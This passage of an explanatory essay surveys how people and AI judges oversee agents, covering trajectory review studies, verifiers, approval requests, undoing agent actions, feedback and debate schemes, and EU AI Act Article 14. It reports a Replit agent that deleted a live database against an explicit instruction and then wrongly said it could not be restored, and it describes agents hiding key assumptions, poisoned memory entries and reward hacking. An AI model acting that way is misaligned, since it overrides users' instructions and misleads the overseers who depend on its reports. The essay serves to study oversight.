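The fault is also hard to locate. Nearly every later step would be sensible if the list were right. The filter works, the room has space for 84 guests, and the number of emails matches the number of names. A reader who compares each step with the one before it will probably object to the deletion at most. The mistake is half a sentence in step 2, and to recognise it the reader has to know which file is current. After step 7, the manager can no longer open both files to compare them.

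### What people miss when they check an agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking records of what an agent did. Each study had 12 participants from a large technology company, all with some experience of agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that works in a web browser. Its display shows the plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

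In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again, so these results belong to the person and the agent together:

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant's online cart | 9 | 1 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

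The participant whose pizza order went wrong had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser cart held only two.

The most common mistake in the aquarium task resembles the one in the charity task. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one and continued the calculation. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the time.

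Participants found the record wordy and repetitive. Four wanted to go back to a faulty step, change it and let the agent continue from there. That would make a trajectory almost as easy to edit as text, provided the effects of the agent's actions from that step onward could also be undone.

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as linked boxes. A "citation" summary justified the answer in prose, with links to screenshots. A "specification" checked the answer against a list of requirements and listed the agent's assumptions. Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, then judged finished tasks:

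| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 min |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 min |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 min |

Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. The reasons people gave for accepting wrong answers are more informative. Most often, they thought the agent's approach was sensible. "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable," one wrote about a wrong answer. A flowchart of the charity's task would also look reasonable, because finding the list, filtering it, booking a room and sending invitations are the right steps.

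The third study had 12 new participants and tested a display that combined the best of these ideas. The display added highlights to the original record, listed the agent's assumptions, and marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Every item linked to its evidence. Each participant judged four answers with the new display and four with the original one, and half of the answers were wrong.

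| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence (1–7) | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People made 48 judgements with each display, so the gain in accuracy was two judgements, from 35 correct to 37. The published averages imply that people rejected two right answers with the original display and none with the new one, and that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The new display made people quicker at rejecting wrong answers but didn't help them reject more, and those who missed an error were more confident than with the original display.

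With so few participants, the changes in speed and confidence are uncertain too. The green ticks may explain some of the extra confidence, because the researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task again themselves, which may have hidden differences between the displays. Several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday life.

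### The time a full reading takes

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, had people check agent trajectories much more thoroughly. They wanted to test AI judges against reliable verdicts on whether agents had completed tasks on websites, phones and desktop computers. Six graduate students in computer science replayed the trajectories, some of which ran to 100 steps. They looked at every screenshot, thought and action, gave a verdict and recorded their reasons. Three students independently judged each of the 1,128 trajectories, and senior reviewers settled disagreements.

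The work took roughly 800 hours, or 43 minutes per trajectory. Each of the three readings therefore took at most 14 minutes on average, since the 800 hours also include the senior reviewers' work. At that rate, one person could read about 170 trajectories in a 40-hour week. A company whose agents carried out 1,000 tasks every working day would need about 30 full-time readers to look at each trajectory once.

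Even these readers were unanimous on only 75% of the trajectories, and a later check of the hardest cases found another 18 wrong labels. Failed runs were much longer than successful ones, so the trajectories most in need of attention take the longest to read. When the students judged a run a failure, they chose its causes from a short list that included bad planning and misreading the screen. Someone repairing the work needs to find the exact step that went wrong, which probably takes longer.

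AI judges are far cheaper than human reviewers. OSReward tested 27 of them, and the most accurate, Claude Opus 4.8, matched the human verdict 89.7% of the time at about ten cents per trajectory. On 284 hard cases it matched only 69.7% of the time, no better than marking every run a failure, because 70% of those runs were failures. Newer models would probably do better.

The judges' mistakes resemble those of Magentic-UI's users. In two-thirds of the judges' errors, they accepted an unfinished task as complete. Removing the agent's written thoughts and actions lowered their accuracy by 7.2 points on average, while showing them a different selection of screenshots changed it by less than half a point. The judges evidently relied more on the agent's written account than on the screenshots.

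### Agreement on the result and on the process

A reviewer can judge whether the agent achieved what the user wanted (the outcome) or how well it went about the task (the process), and the two judgments may differ. For example, an agent that finds the right product but can't buy it because the shop requires a login has followed a good process but reached a bad outcome.

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, had annotators judge both for 106 web trajectories, with at least two people per trajectory. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

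κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which came to 0.53–0.57 for outcomes and 0.36–0.45 for processes. If two people would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.55 means that they agree on about 78% of cases, and a kappa of 0.40 means 70%.

The annotators disagreed about the process even though they had practised on ten trajectories and used the same criteria. This is a problem for anyone who wants people to grade an agent's individual steps, including developers who train models on labelled reasoning steps.

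The steps that follow a mistake are particularly hard to score. The charity's agent chose the wrong file once, but that error affected the room, the database entries and the emails. Rosset and colleagues built an AI verifier that tries to count such a mistake only once, using criteria that don't depend on one another. This is a fair way to score the agent and is useful for training, but the score is a poor measure of how much work correction takes, because the manager has to fix every step that the mistake affected.

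Outcomes can be ambiguous too. If someone asks for a table through the booking site Resy and the agent books it through OpenTable instead, some users would be satisfied and others wouldn't. Rosset and colleagues tell annotators to assume that most users care mainly about getting the table.

After giving their own verdicts, the annotators saw the AI verifier's verdicts and reasons. They changed 16.6% of their outcome judgements, nearly always from success to failure, because the verifier had pointed out a fault they had missed, though some may simply have deferred to it. Measured against human labels on two sets of trajectories, the verifier accepted 1% and 8% of the failed runs and rejected about three in ten of the successful ones. Someone who relied on it would miss few failures but would have to re-examine many successful runs.

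### Which decisions a person needs to see

Reading would take much less time if software could pick out the few decisions that matter. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, looked for such decisions in 100 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. In each one, the user had eventually objected to something. They had corrected the agent, rejected its approach, reported a failure or revised a requirement. The researchers traced the objection back to the decision that caused it and sorted the decisions by importance:

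- An agent must disclose a decision that breaks an explicit instruction, changes what the task means or what evidence it rests on, risks a lot of rework, or would probably have led the user to choose differently.
- A decision is worth disclosing if it is easier to revise but still affects the scope, quality, cost, compatibility or upkeep of the work.

One agent, for example, was cleaning up after a session in a way that risked deleting saved data the user wanted to keep. By the same standard, the charity's agent should have told the manager that it had found two lists and picked one, but it didn't need to mention which font it used for the invitations.

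One or two passages from the record were enough to establish each decision, but the records were long. The median record in the longest third had about 86,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At three-quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, a person would need about four and a half hours to read it.

AI monitors also found the right passages less often in longer records. The three models with results broken down by session length cited at least one of the right passages in 67% of the shortest sessions and 42% of the longest. When software first grouped the record into activities and linked each to its evidence, the figure for the longest sessions rose to 53%. The test included no human readers, who may get lost in long records for different reasons.

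The sessions also leave out decisions that users never noticed and so never objected to, which may include some of the most harmful ones. The researchers kept only sessions with a single decision of this kind, but an ordinary session may contain several.

They then added a review tool to the coding agent Codex and tried it on five research tasks adapted from real problems. In one, the plan didn't specify whether accuracy or recall mattered more, so the agent asked and the user chose accuracy. In another, the agent's checks of a connection to an outside service had passed only because they reused a stored response. Codex disclosed all five problems with the tool and none without it. Five selected cases can't show how often the tool would help, but they do show that a useful disclosure can be a sentence or two that a person can answer in seconds.

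### Checking something shorter than the record

Some agents turn their past trajectories into short written lessons and consult them during later tasks. One lesson might be that Slide Sorter View is a good way to move around a presentation. In *VerificAgent* (Nguyen, Desai and colleagues, 2025), people checked these lessons before the agent used them.

In a small internal study, experienced annotators checked ten sets of 50 lessons. Each set took about an hour with a spreadsheet (72 seconds per lesson) and seven minutes (8.4 seconds per lesson) with a tool that highlighted doubtful phrases and let annotators accept or edit a lesson with one click. Nguyen and colleagues didn't compare how many bad lessons were accepted by mistake, so the annotators may have been faster partly because they checked less carefully.

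Highlights didn't make professional translators consistently faster, but they have to read the text around a highlighted word anyway. Someone can often judge a lesson without reading anything else, because it is a separate statement. Correcting it can also prevent the same mistake in many later runs.

Human review also caught dangerous lessons. Nguyen and colleagues gave an agent 60 malicious instructions to see whether they would end up in its memory. Thirteen got past the automatic filters, including "Never ask permission before deleting old file versions", and human reviewers removed all 13. But a busy agent may produce thousands of memory entries a day, and checking 3,000 at 8.4 seconds each would take seven hours.

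Another way to avoid reading the record is to inspect the files, databases and settings after the agent has finished. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI verifier to do this, because a trajectory can appear successful even though the agent never saved its edits. On Android tasks, the verifier accepted 7.7% of failed runs, compared with 15.4% for an AI judge that worked from the supplied observations. On desktop tasks, the figures were 13.9% and 27.9%. Some of the improvement comes from counting undecided runs, about a fifth of the total, as rejections. In practice, a person might have to check those runs.

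Wei's point that checking can be easier than doing also holds for agents. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55.9% of a set of desktop tasks, but judged 83.1% of attempts correctly when it could examine the machine.

A person can use the same shortcut, but it doesn't reveal every fault. The charity's manager could look through the 84 names in the sent-mail folder in a few minutes, but would discover that 45 people were missing only if they thought of a donor who should have been there or knew about the other list.

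### Restoring, compensating and living with the result

Once the manager knows what went wrong, they have to deal with each of the agent's actions separately:

| Action | Possible remedy | What the remedy can't put right |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted the corrected spreadsheet | Restore it from a backup | Any edits made after the backup |
| Marked 84 people as invited | Restore the database or change the entries back | Little, if nobody has acted on them |
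| Booked a room that is too small | Cancel it and book a larger one | The deposit, if the venue keeps it |
| Emailed the wrong nine people | Send an apology | They have read the invitation |

A snapshot is a stored copy of a machine or database at one moment. Restoring it can take little work but, as with the online shop's backup, erases everything people have entered since. This collateral change may be large.

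It would be better to reverse only the agent's changes, but that requires a list of them. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) produce such lists when they train web agents on sandboxed copies of services such as email and calendars. They take snapshots of the database before and after each run and compare them row by row. An AI judge checks whether the differences match the task, and the system resets the database before the next run. The same comparison could show the charity the 84 entries its agent had altered, much as a comparison view shows a programmer the edited lines. If staff were also using the database, the comparison would have to separate the agent's changes from theirs.

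Cui and colleagues report that even in a test environment, restoring a virtual machine from a snapshot is slow and takes a lot of storage. Repeating the agent's actions to get back to the same point is unreliable, because the computer may respond differently the second time. They avoid most of these problems by letting their verifier repeat its checks in read-only mode. Outside a test environment, a user can't take a snapshot of a hotel's booking system or somebody else's inbox.

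When the earlier state can't be restored, it may still be possible to compensate with a new action that offsets the old one, such as cancelling a booking, returning a purchase or correcting a public statement. Compensation takes time and often costs money. It also leaves traces, since people who receive an apology, for example, will remember it.

Some actions are final because another person has already learned or done something as a result. An email becomes final only when somebody reads it, so some email programs hold each message for a few seconds to let the sender cancel it. A delay like this makes an action easy to reverse, but only if somebody notices the mistake before the delay ends.

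Agents can cause side effects even when they complete a task. The OSReward annotators looked for actions beyond what the user had asked for in 440 successful runs. They found minor ones in 59, such as briefly archiving an email or putting an extra item in a shopping cart. These effects were negligible, or the agent had reversed them before it finished. One other run did lasting damage. The annotators didn't score failed runs for side effects, so the overall rate could be higher.

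Side effects also make starting again more expensive, as resetting the scene does with robots. If cleaning up after each failed attempt takes U minutes, including the attempt just rejected, repair takes less work when

L + R + V < (I + U)/q.

If reading a trajectory takes 14 minutes, cleaning up takes an hour and half of all attempts succeed, starting over takes an average of 148 minutes, compared with 28 if there were no side effects. Repair also requires undoing some actions, which R includes, but it can leave good work in place. The charity can let 75 of its invitations stand, whereas an agent starting over without a record of them would invite those people twice.

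### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI agent. According to his posts on X, the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He had told it to make no more changes without his permission.

The agent then told Lemkin that it couldn't restore the data. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have rebuilt the records by hand. Anyone recovering from an agent's mistake should therefore check for themselves what can be undone instead of relying on the agent's answer.

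The deleted data could be recovered because Replit had kept an earlier state that the agent hadn't destroyed. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company would separate development databases from live ones. An agent working on a separate copy can still make the same mistake, but a person can catch it before it affects the real data. Pull requests similarly let programmers catch mistakes before changes are merged into the main code.

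### Asking for approval at critical points

When neither a copy nor a backup is available, the agent can ask before it acts. The Fara-1.5 agents do this at critical points, which occur when they are about to do something irreversible, such as paying or submitting a form, or when they lack information that only the user has. Their predecessor, Fara-7B, learned always to stop there, so the user had to complete the purchase or send the message. Fara-1.5 can take the final step if the user agrees.

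Awadallah and colleagues classify each task by whether the user has authorised the irreversible action, specified the task completely, and supplied the necessary personal details. The three yes-or-no answers give eight combinations. Here are four of them:

| Permission given | Task complete | Personal details supplied | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Ask for what is missing, fill in the form, then ask for permission |
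| No | Yes | Yes | Fill in the form, then ask for permission |
| Yes | No | Yes | Ask for what is missing, then submit |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Submit without asking |

The agent may pay for a flight if the user says "You have my permission to submit the purchase", but not if the user only says "Book me a flight". During training, the researchers discarded any run in which the agent passed a critical point without the approval it needed.

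Such an agent would probably have stopped before paying the charity's deposit and again before sending the emails. But the mistake was in step 2, where the agent only opened a file. If the agent later asked "Send 84 invitations?", the manager would have little reason to refuse. A better request would be "Send invitations to the 84 people in 'Donors 2025'? I didn't use 'Donors 2025 (2)'." The manager could then catch the mistake without reading the trajectory. An approval request is much more useful if it includes the assumptions behind the action.

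An approval request helps only if people read it. Awadallah and colleagues used a simulated user in training and a fixed reply in their automatic tests, so their results show how the agent behaves, not how carefully people respond. In the first Magentic-UI study, three of the 12 participants raised concerns about what the agent was doing but decided not to check. One of them noticed that the agent had left the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." They weren't answering approval requests at the time, but people who are may also be tempted not to check.

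A high approval rate wouldn't prove that people had stopped reading the requests, because most requests may deserve approval. A better test would include some requests that people should refuse and count how many of those they approve, as Sarti and colleagues did by planting errors in translations.

It can even be sensible not to read a request. By Lijo's rule, if finding the problem in a request takes half a minute, reading saves time only when more than one request in ten is bad if a mistake wastes five minutes, or more than one in 600 if it wastes five hours. An agent that presents both kinds of request in the same way will mostly show people ones that aren't worth reading, and they may skip the important one out of habit. Asking only at critical points makes this less likely.

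People also need more choices than yes or no when an agent asks for approval. Four participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to suggest an alternative. Motional's remote helpers can already do this when a driverless car proposes a route. With that option, the charity's manager could correct the whole task by replying "Use the other list" before the agent paid the deposit.

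## Which oversight schemes depend on cheap editing

The main methods for training AI systems on human judgement are best known from chatbots, so they may rely on outputs being as easy to edit as text, and may not work for video, robots and agents. Whether they do depends on what a person, or an AI model in the person's place, has to do. Some methods only require comparing two outputs or reading one in full. Others require pointing to part of an output, rewriting that part or reversing its effects.

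### Choosing the better of two outputs

In preference comparison, a person says which of two outputs is better. An influential early version trained simulated robots and Atari players, not chatbots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, ran three processes at the same time:

1. The robot acts, and a learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more predicted reward.
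2. Software picks two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long. A person chooses the better one, calls them equal or says they can't compare them.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to predict the reward at each moment.

If r₁ and r₂ are the predicted rewards added up over each clip, the model puts the chance that a person prefers the first clip at

e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)).

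If the predicted rewards for two clips total 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a person chooses the first clip is 73%. If people keep choosing the second, training changes the predicted rewards until they fit those choices.

The person only picks the better of two clips and doesn't have to explain what was wrong with the other, because the reward model infers this from many choices. Contractors took three to five seconds per pair. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. They designed the method, which requires no editing, for behaviour that people can recognise but not demonstrate.

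Comparing pairs of outputs requires inspecting them, which takes longer for longer outputs. Watching 900 pairs of 20-second clips once would take ten hours. Reading 900 pairs of agent trajectories, at 14 minutes per trajectory, would take 420 hours.

So developers still cut long recordings into segments. *PAWS* (2026) uses short, fixed-length segments because people find it hard to give reliable preferences over long trajectories. *SP3O* (2026) also learns from pairs of segments, but trains the policy without a reward model.

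This only works if people can judge a segment on its own. Christiano and colleagues' method failed to get past the first level of the game Qbert with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. Segments of agent records are likely to be even harder to judge. A segment in which the charity's agent emails 84 invitations looks fine unless the viewer knows that the agent used the wrong list.

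People can also compare only what they can see. Christiano and colleagues removed the robot tasks' penalty for using too much force because force doesn't show up in a clip. People also have to keep comparing as the system changes. When the reward model learned only from early comparisons, the Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies.

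### Demonstrations and users' corrections

People can produce good outputs for a model to imitate, rather than judge the model's own. This works only if they can make the output. They can write an email or steer a robot's gripper, but few could paint one photorealistic frame, let alone the 240 in a ten-second clip. A camera can supply video demonstrations, but only of things that somebody can film.

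Correcting a draft often takes less work than producing an output from scratch, and it shows the model which part was wrong. In *ToolComp* (2025), annotators corrected agents that use software tools to answer questions. At each step, an annotator marked the agent's thought, its action and the action's input as correct or incorrect. If the step was wrong, the annotator had to rewrite it before the agent could continue. This produced a valid chain of steps to the final answer and a record of every correction.

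People can edit the agent's steps because the steps are in writing and the agent waits after each one. An agent that sends emails would have to wait before sending them. A moving robot often can't wait, so in takeover-based learning people steer it instead of rewriting its plan.

Corrections may also add little to a simple verdict, as when people corrected descriptions of video clips. Developers can learn from verdicts even where editing is easy. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites the coding tool Cursor, whose developers analysed more than 400 million accept-or-reject decisions a day on its suggestions and found that a suggestion's timing mattered as much as its content.

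Users can accept or reject a picture as easily as they can a piece of text. But a rejection doesn't show what the user wanted, and someone may accept a flawed suggestion because they plan to fix it later. Learning from edits therefore depends on editing being easy, though developers can use accept-or-reject decisions instead if they can collect enough of them.

### Critique and revision

*Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced a way to train a model to be harmless without human labels for harmlessness. The model answers a request, criticises its answer against a written principle and rewrites it. Developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers, and its choices replace human preferences.

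Revisions were more harmless when the model wrote a critique first. Crowdworkers rated the final model's behaviour at least as highly as that of a model trained on human feedback about harmlessness.

People write the principles, but the model revises the answers, so the revisions take machine time rather than human labour. The model can also rewrite the whole answer. Unintended changes matter less than in a document someone wants to keep, because the new answer only has to be a better training example.

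A revision used for training has to be better than the original. This is harder to ensure with images because image editors often change parts of the picture they weren't meant to. If a revision corrects a hand but distorts the face, and the critic doesn't notice, the model learns from a bad example.

One way to make a picture easier to edit is to make it more like text, as Codex did by rebuilding charts and web pages as code before changing them. Developers can cut failures out of a robot's recording, as HELP's software does, but cutting can't create the movement the robot should have made.

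Developers can also skip revision and choose the best of several attempts. This can work better than revision even for text. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that models argued more persuasively when software picked the best of several drafts than when a model refined a draft after critiques. Developers can select robot videos the same way, by having RoboGaze's checker rank several versions.

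Critique and revision therefore works best with outputs that are easy to edit, but its main purpose, producing better training examples without human labels, can be achieved without editing.

### Labelling each step

A wrong answer to a maths problem may contain nine good steps and one bad one. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared feedback on the final result with feedback on every step. They collected 800,000 human labels for individual steps. Training on step labels worked significantly better, and the resulting model solved 78% of a representative sample of MATH benchmark problems. The comparison is now more useful than the score, since current models would score much higher.

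People can label a step without changing it, as long as the output has steps they can tell apart and judge. Maths solutions and agent records have such steps, but generated pictures don't, because a viewer could hardly say which of an image model's half-finished pictures contained the mistake.

A robot's movement is continuous, so someone has to decide where each step begins and ends. π∗0.6 avoids much of this work because people label only whole attempts and a model scores the individual actions.

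In agent records, the steps after a mistake are hard to label because they may be sensible responses to a false assumption. ToolComp's annotators avoided this problem by correcting the wrong step before the agent went on, so every later step followed from a valid one. An annotator could have prevented the charity agent's wrong invitations this way, but only by noticing the false assumption in step 2 before the agent continued.

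AI models can do some of the labelling. In *StepSafe* (2026), GPT-5.6 proposed safety labels for agents' steps, and a second model checked them without seeing GPT-5.6's reasoning. The second model looked for typical errors, such as treating a proposed action as already carried out, and could accept, revise or reject each label. Software then confirmed that every quotation given as evidence matched the record exactly and that no label relied on later events.

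An exact match proves that a quotation is real, but not that it supports the label. Software can confirm that a video clip includes the 31.1-second mark, but someone still has to check whether the gripper passes through the glass. Step labels therefore need outputs with recognisable steps, and they are easier to check when those steps are in writing.

### Critics that help a human judge

A model can also point out faults and leave the verdict to a person. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained models to write critiques of code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). When the code contained naturally occurring errors by language models, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. They also found hundreds of errors in mostly non-code ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless".

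The critics sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead the person using them. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

A critique saves time when a person can check it faster than they could find the fault themselves. A programmer can run the input that supposedly crashes the program, and a video reviewer can skip to the three seconds where the fault supposedly occurs. But frequent false alarms, like those from RoboGaze's basic checker, can use up the time saved.

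Critics of images and video also have to use the visual evidence. As a baseline, *VideoJudge* (2025) tested text-only judges that received a detailed description instead of the video. Such a judge can't detect a half-second fault that the description leaves out.

Even judges that receive the picture may make little use of it. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) cites research which found that AI judges tend to prefer the more informative of two answers, even if it contradicts the picture. On one benchmark, supplying the picture improved their accuracy by less than 5%. Such tests may be partly at fault, because the answer that matches the picture is usually also the more fluent one, so a judge can often choose it without using the picture.

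Researchers can test whether a judge uses the picture by altering the picture, leaving the text unchanged and seeing whether the verdict changes. If it doesn't, the judge may have ignored the picture or been unable to see the alteration. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* therefore adds a second test, in which the picture stays unchanged and the judge has to detect a planted visual error. A judge that detects the error better than one without the picture must be using the picture.

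Close-ups can help a model answer questions about fine details in pictures. In *Look Where It Counts* (2026), software searched each picture for the region most useful for answering the question. Giving the model a close-up of that region raised its accuracy from about 70% to 85%. Software can also check that a close-up comes from the original picture, much as it can check a quotation.

But a right answer next to a relevant close-up doesn't prove that the model relied on the close-up. *Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* (2026) tests this by changing which answer the evidence supports and measuring how far the evidence's effect moves to the new answer. A new method raised this measure from 0.512 to 0.651. When the evidence had to come from the raw inputs, the method also improved the accuracy of four models by an average of 5.7 percentage points.

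People can use critics for any modality without editing the output, but how much work this saves depends on how accurate the critics are and how easily a person can check their claims.

### Debate and evidence that can't lie

If one critic can mislead a judge, a second model can argue against it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two models answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner based on which model gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

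In the first experiment, the judge was a simple classifier of handwritten digits that saw only the few pixels the debaters revealed. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. Irving and colleagues stress that debaters must not be able to falsify the evidence they reveal, and in this experiment they could choose which pixels to show but couldn't change their colour.

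Debate could also make it easier to find a fault in a long process. Suppose a defender and a critic debate a calculation with 100 steps. The critic says which half contains the error, the defender gives the result at the midpoint of that half, and they continue until they disagree about a single step. This takes about seven rounds, and the judge has to check only that step.

Debaters could search an agent's trajectory in a similar way, though Irving and colleagues didn't test this. In the charity example, the judge would end up at step 2 and have to compare the two spreadsheets, but the agent has deleted one of them. The method also can't settle what an agent's next action will lead to if that depends on chance or on other people.

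Khan and colleagues tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer, and 60% when they saw only the question and possible answers. The figures for AI judges were 76%, 54% and 48%.

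Verified quotations are harder to provide for pictures when the judge can't see them. Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, had pairs of vision models debate questions about pictures on which they disagreed. The judge was a text-only model that received a description of the picture from each debater instead of verified quotations. The table shows accuracy on the questions where each model disagreed with another:

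| Vision model | With debate | With consultancy | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 60.5% | 59.9% | 55.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 58.6% | 55.3% | 45.2% |
| Molmo-D | 58.7% | 51.7% | 37.7% |
| Molmo-O | 59.3% | 46.5% | 30.7% |

Debate helped most in disagreements involving weaker models. It beat consultancy by only 0.6 points for Qwen2.5-VL, the strongest model. Adhikari and Lapata also found that results sometimes got worse when one debater was much stronger than the other.

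These results can't be compared directly with Khan and colleagues', because the models and questions differ. But a description can contain an invented detail, which a judge can't check without seeing the picture. A judge who can see it may be able to use close-ups instead of a description.

How much the judge checks also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming problems and grid puzzles with five pairings of a stronger debater and a weaker AI judge. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three pairings, mainly by stopping it from accepting wrong answers. It made no significant difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked less once it had a critic's argument to read.

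A single critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest a shorter procedure in which one model answers, another criticises and the judge decides. The study covered only five pairings, so it is uncertain when this will work.

Judges used in training need a rule for evidence they can't check. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which studies debate in mathematics, the judge must reject a solution that relies on an advanced theorem without proving it, because the debater might have made the theorem up.

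Debate is harder to use with robots. Irving and colleagues suggest one debate per action. For a robot that receives 50 commands a second, that means 10,000 debates in 200 seconds, so a model trained on human verdicts would have to judge nearly all of them. The debaters would also have to show what an action will cause. A world model can generate a video of the outcome, but the video may be wrong, so a judge can't treat it as proof.

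### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will legally require human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to monitor the system, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to decide not to use the system, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

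The requirement doesn't apply yet. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because technical standards were late:

| Type of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered by the product safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

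Most systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The regulation also moved machinery to a section of Annex I where the product's own safety law generally replaces Article 14, so many industrial robots will come under the machinery rules.

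An overseer can disregard an output without editing it, for example by throwing away a radiotherapy outline and drawing another. Overriding an output takes more labour if the overseer has to supply the right result, but it is usually possible while the output is still waiting for approval.

An AI output is harder to reverse once it has had an effect. A recruiter can change "reject" to "invite" in a database, but the change comes too late if someone else has already taken the job. A clinician can correct an outline after radiation treatment, but the patient has already received the dose.

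Article 14 says that oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If a decision's effects can't be undone, the ability to reverse it serves that aim only before it takes effect, so the system should hold the decision for a person to check. Article 14 could also be read as covering only the output, which would make changing the database entry enough, but that reading fits the stated aim less well. The Commission has to issue guidelines on applying these requirements, which may clarify the point.

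For a published video, reversal could mean taking it down, but that doesn't delete other people's copies or make viewers forget it. Most published videos wouldn't fall under Article 14 anyway. The National Law Review lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education and critical infrastructure, not advertising or entertainment. Article 50 separately requires providers of video generators to mark synthetic content in a way that machines can detect. For generators on the market before August 2026, the deadline was 2 December 2026.

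A stop button suits robots and agents better, but it only prevents further actions. The system also needs to stop in a safe state, because a driverless car may be in danger if it stops in a traffic lane, and an agent that stops halfway through a transfer between two databases may leave errors in both.

Article 14 sets no minimum for the share of outputs people must check or the time they must spend on each. Its closest equivalent is a rule for remote biometric identification systems. At least two competent people must separately verify each match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions in policing and border control. If each check took one minute, checking 1,000 matches a day twice would take about 33 hours of labour.

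The law doesn't generally assume that all outputs are as easy to edit as text. But the word "reverse" can still give false security if a company assumes that being able to change a record means it can undo harm.

### Do these schemes assume that outputs are easy to edit?

The argument that oversight depends on easy correction is strongest for systems that act in the world. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out that people can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, whereas an agent can turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse. They sort uses by risk, from drafts that a person reviews, through code deployment, where harm is serious but recoverable, to healthcare and critical infrastructure, where it may be irreversible. They warn that organisations sometimes apply safeguards meant for the lowest-risk uses to the highest-risk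 ones. Their framework is untested, but this warning fits the evidence on agents and driverless cars.

Several training methods also work better with text, because a person can rewrite one step of a written plan, label each line of a proof or quote a sentence that software can verify. Correcting half a second of movement in a video is harder, and a picture has no steps to label.

However, preference comparison worked on simulated robots before it became common for chatbots, and the first debate experiment used image pixels, both without anyone having to edit an output. People can reject a bad picture or a failed robot attempt without knowing how to fix it. Helper models could also make every kind of output faster to inspect, and they are improving quickly.

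Revision and learning from edits require somebody to change part of the output, whereas debate and step labels only require somebody to point to it. A close-up of a picture or three seconds of a video can be good evidence of a fault even if nobody can repair it.

| Scheme | Does it depend on cheap editing? | What limits it outside text |
|---|---|---|
| Preference comparison | No | Long outputs, and faults that depend on earlier events |
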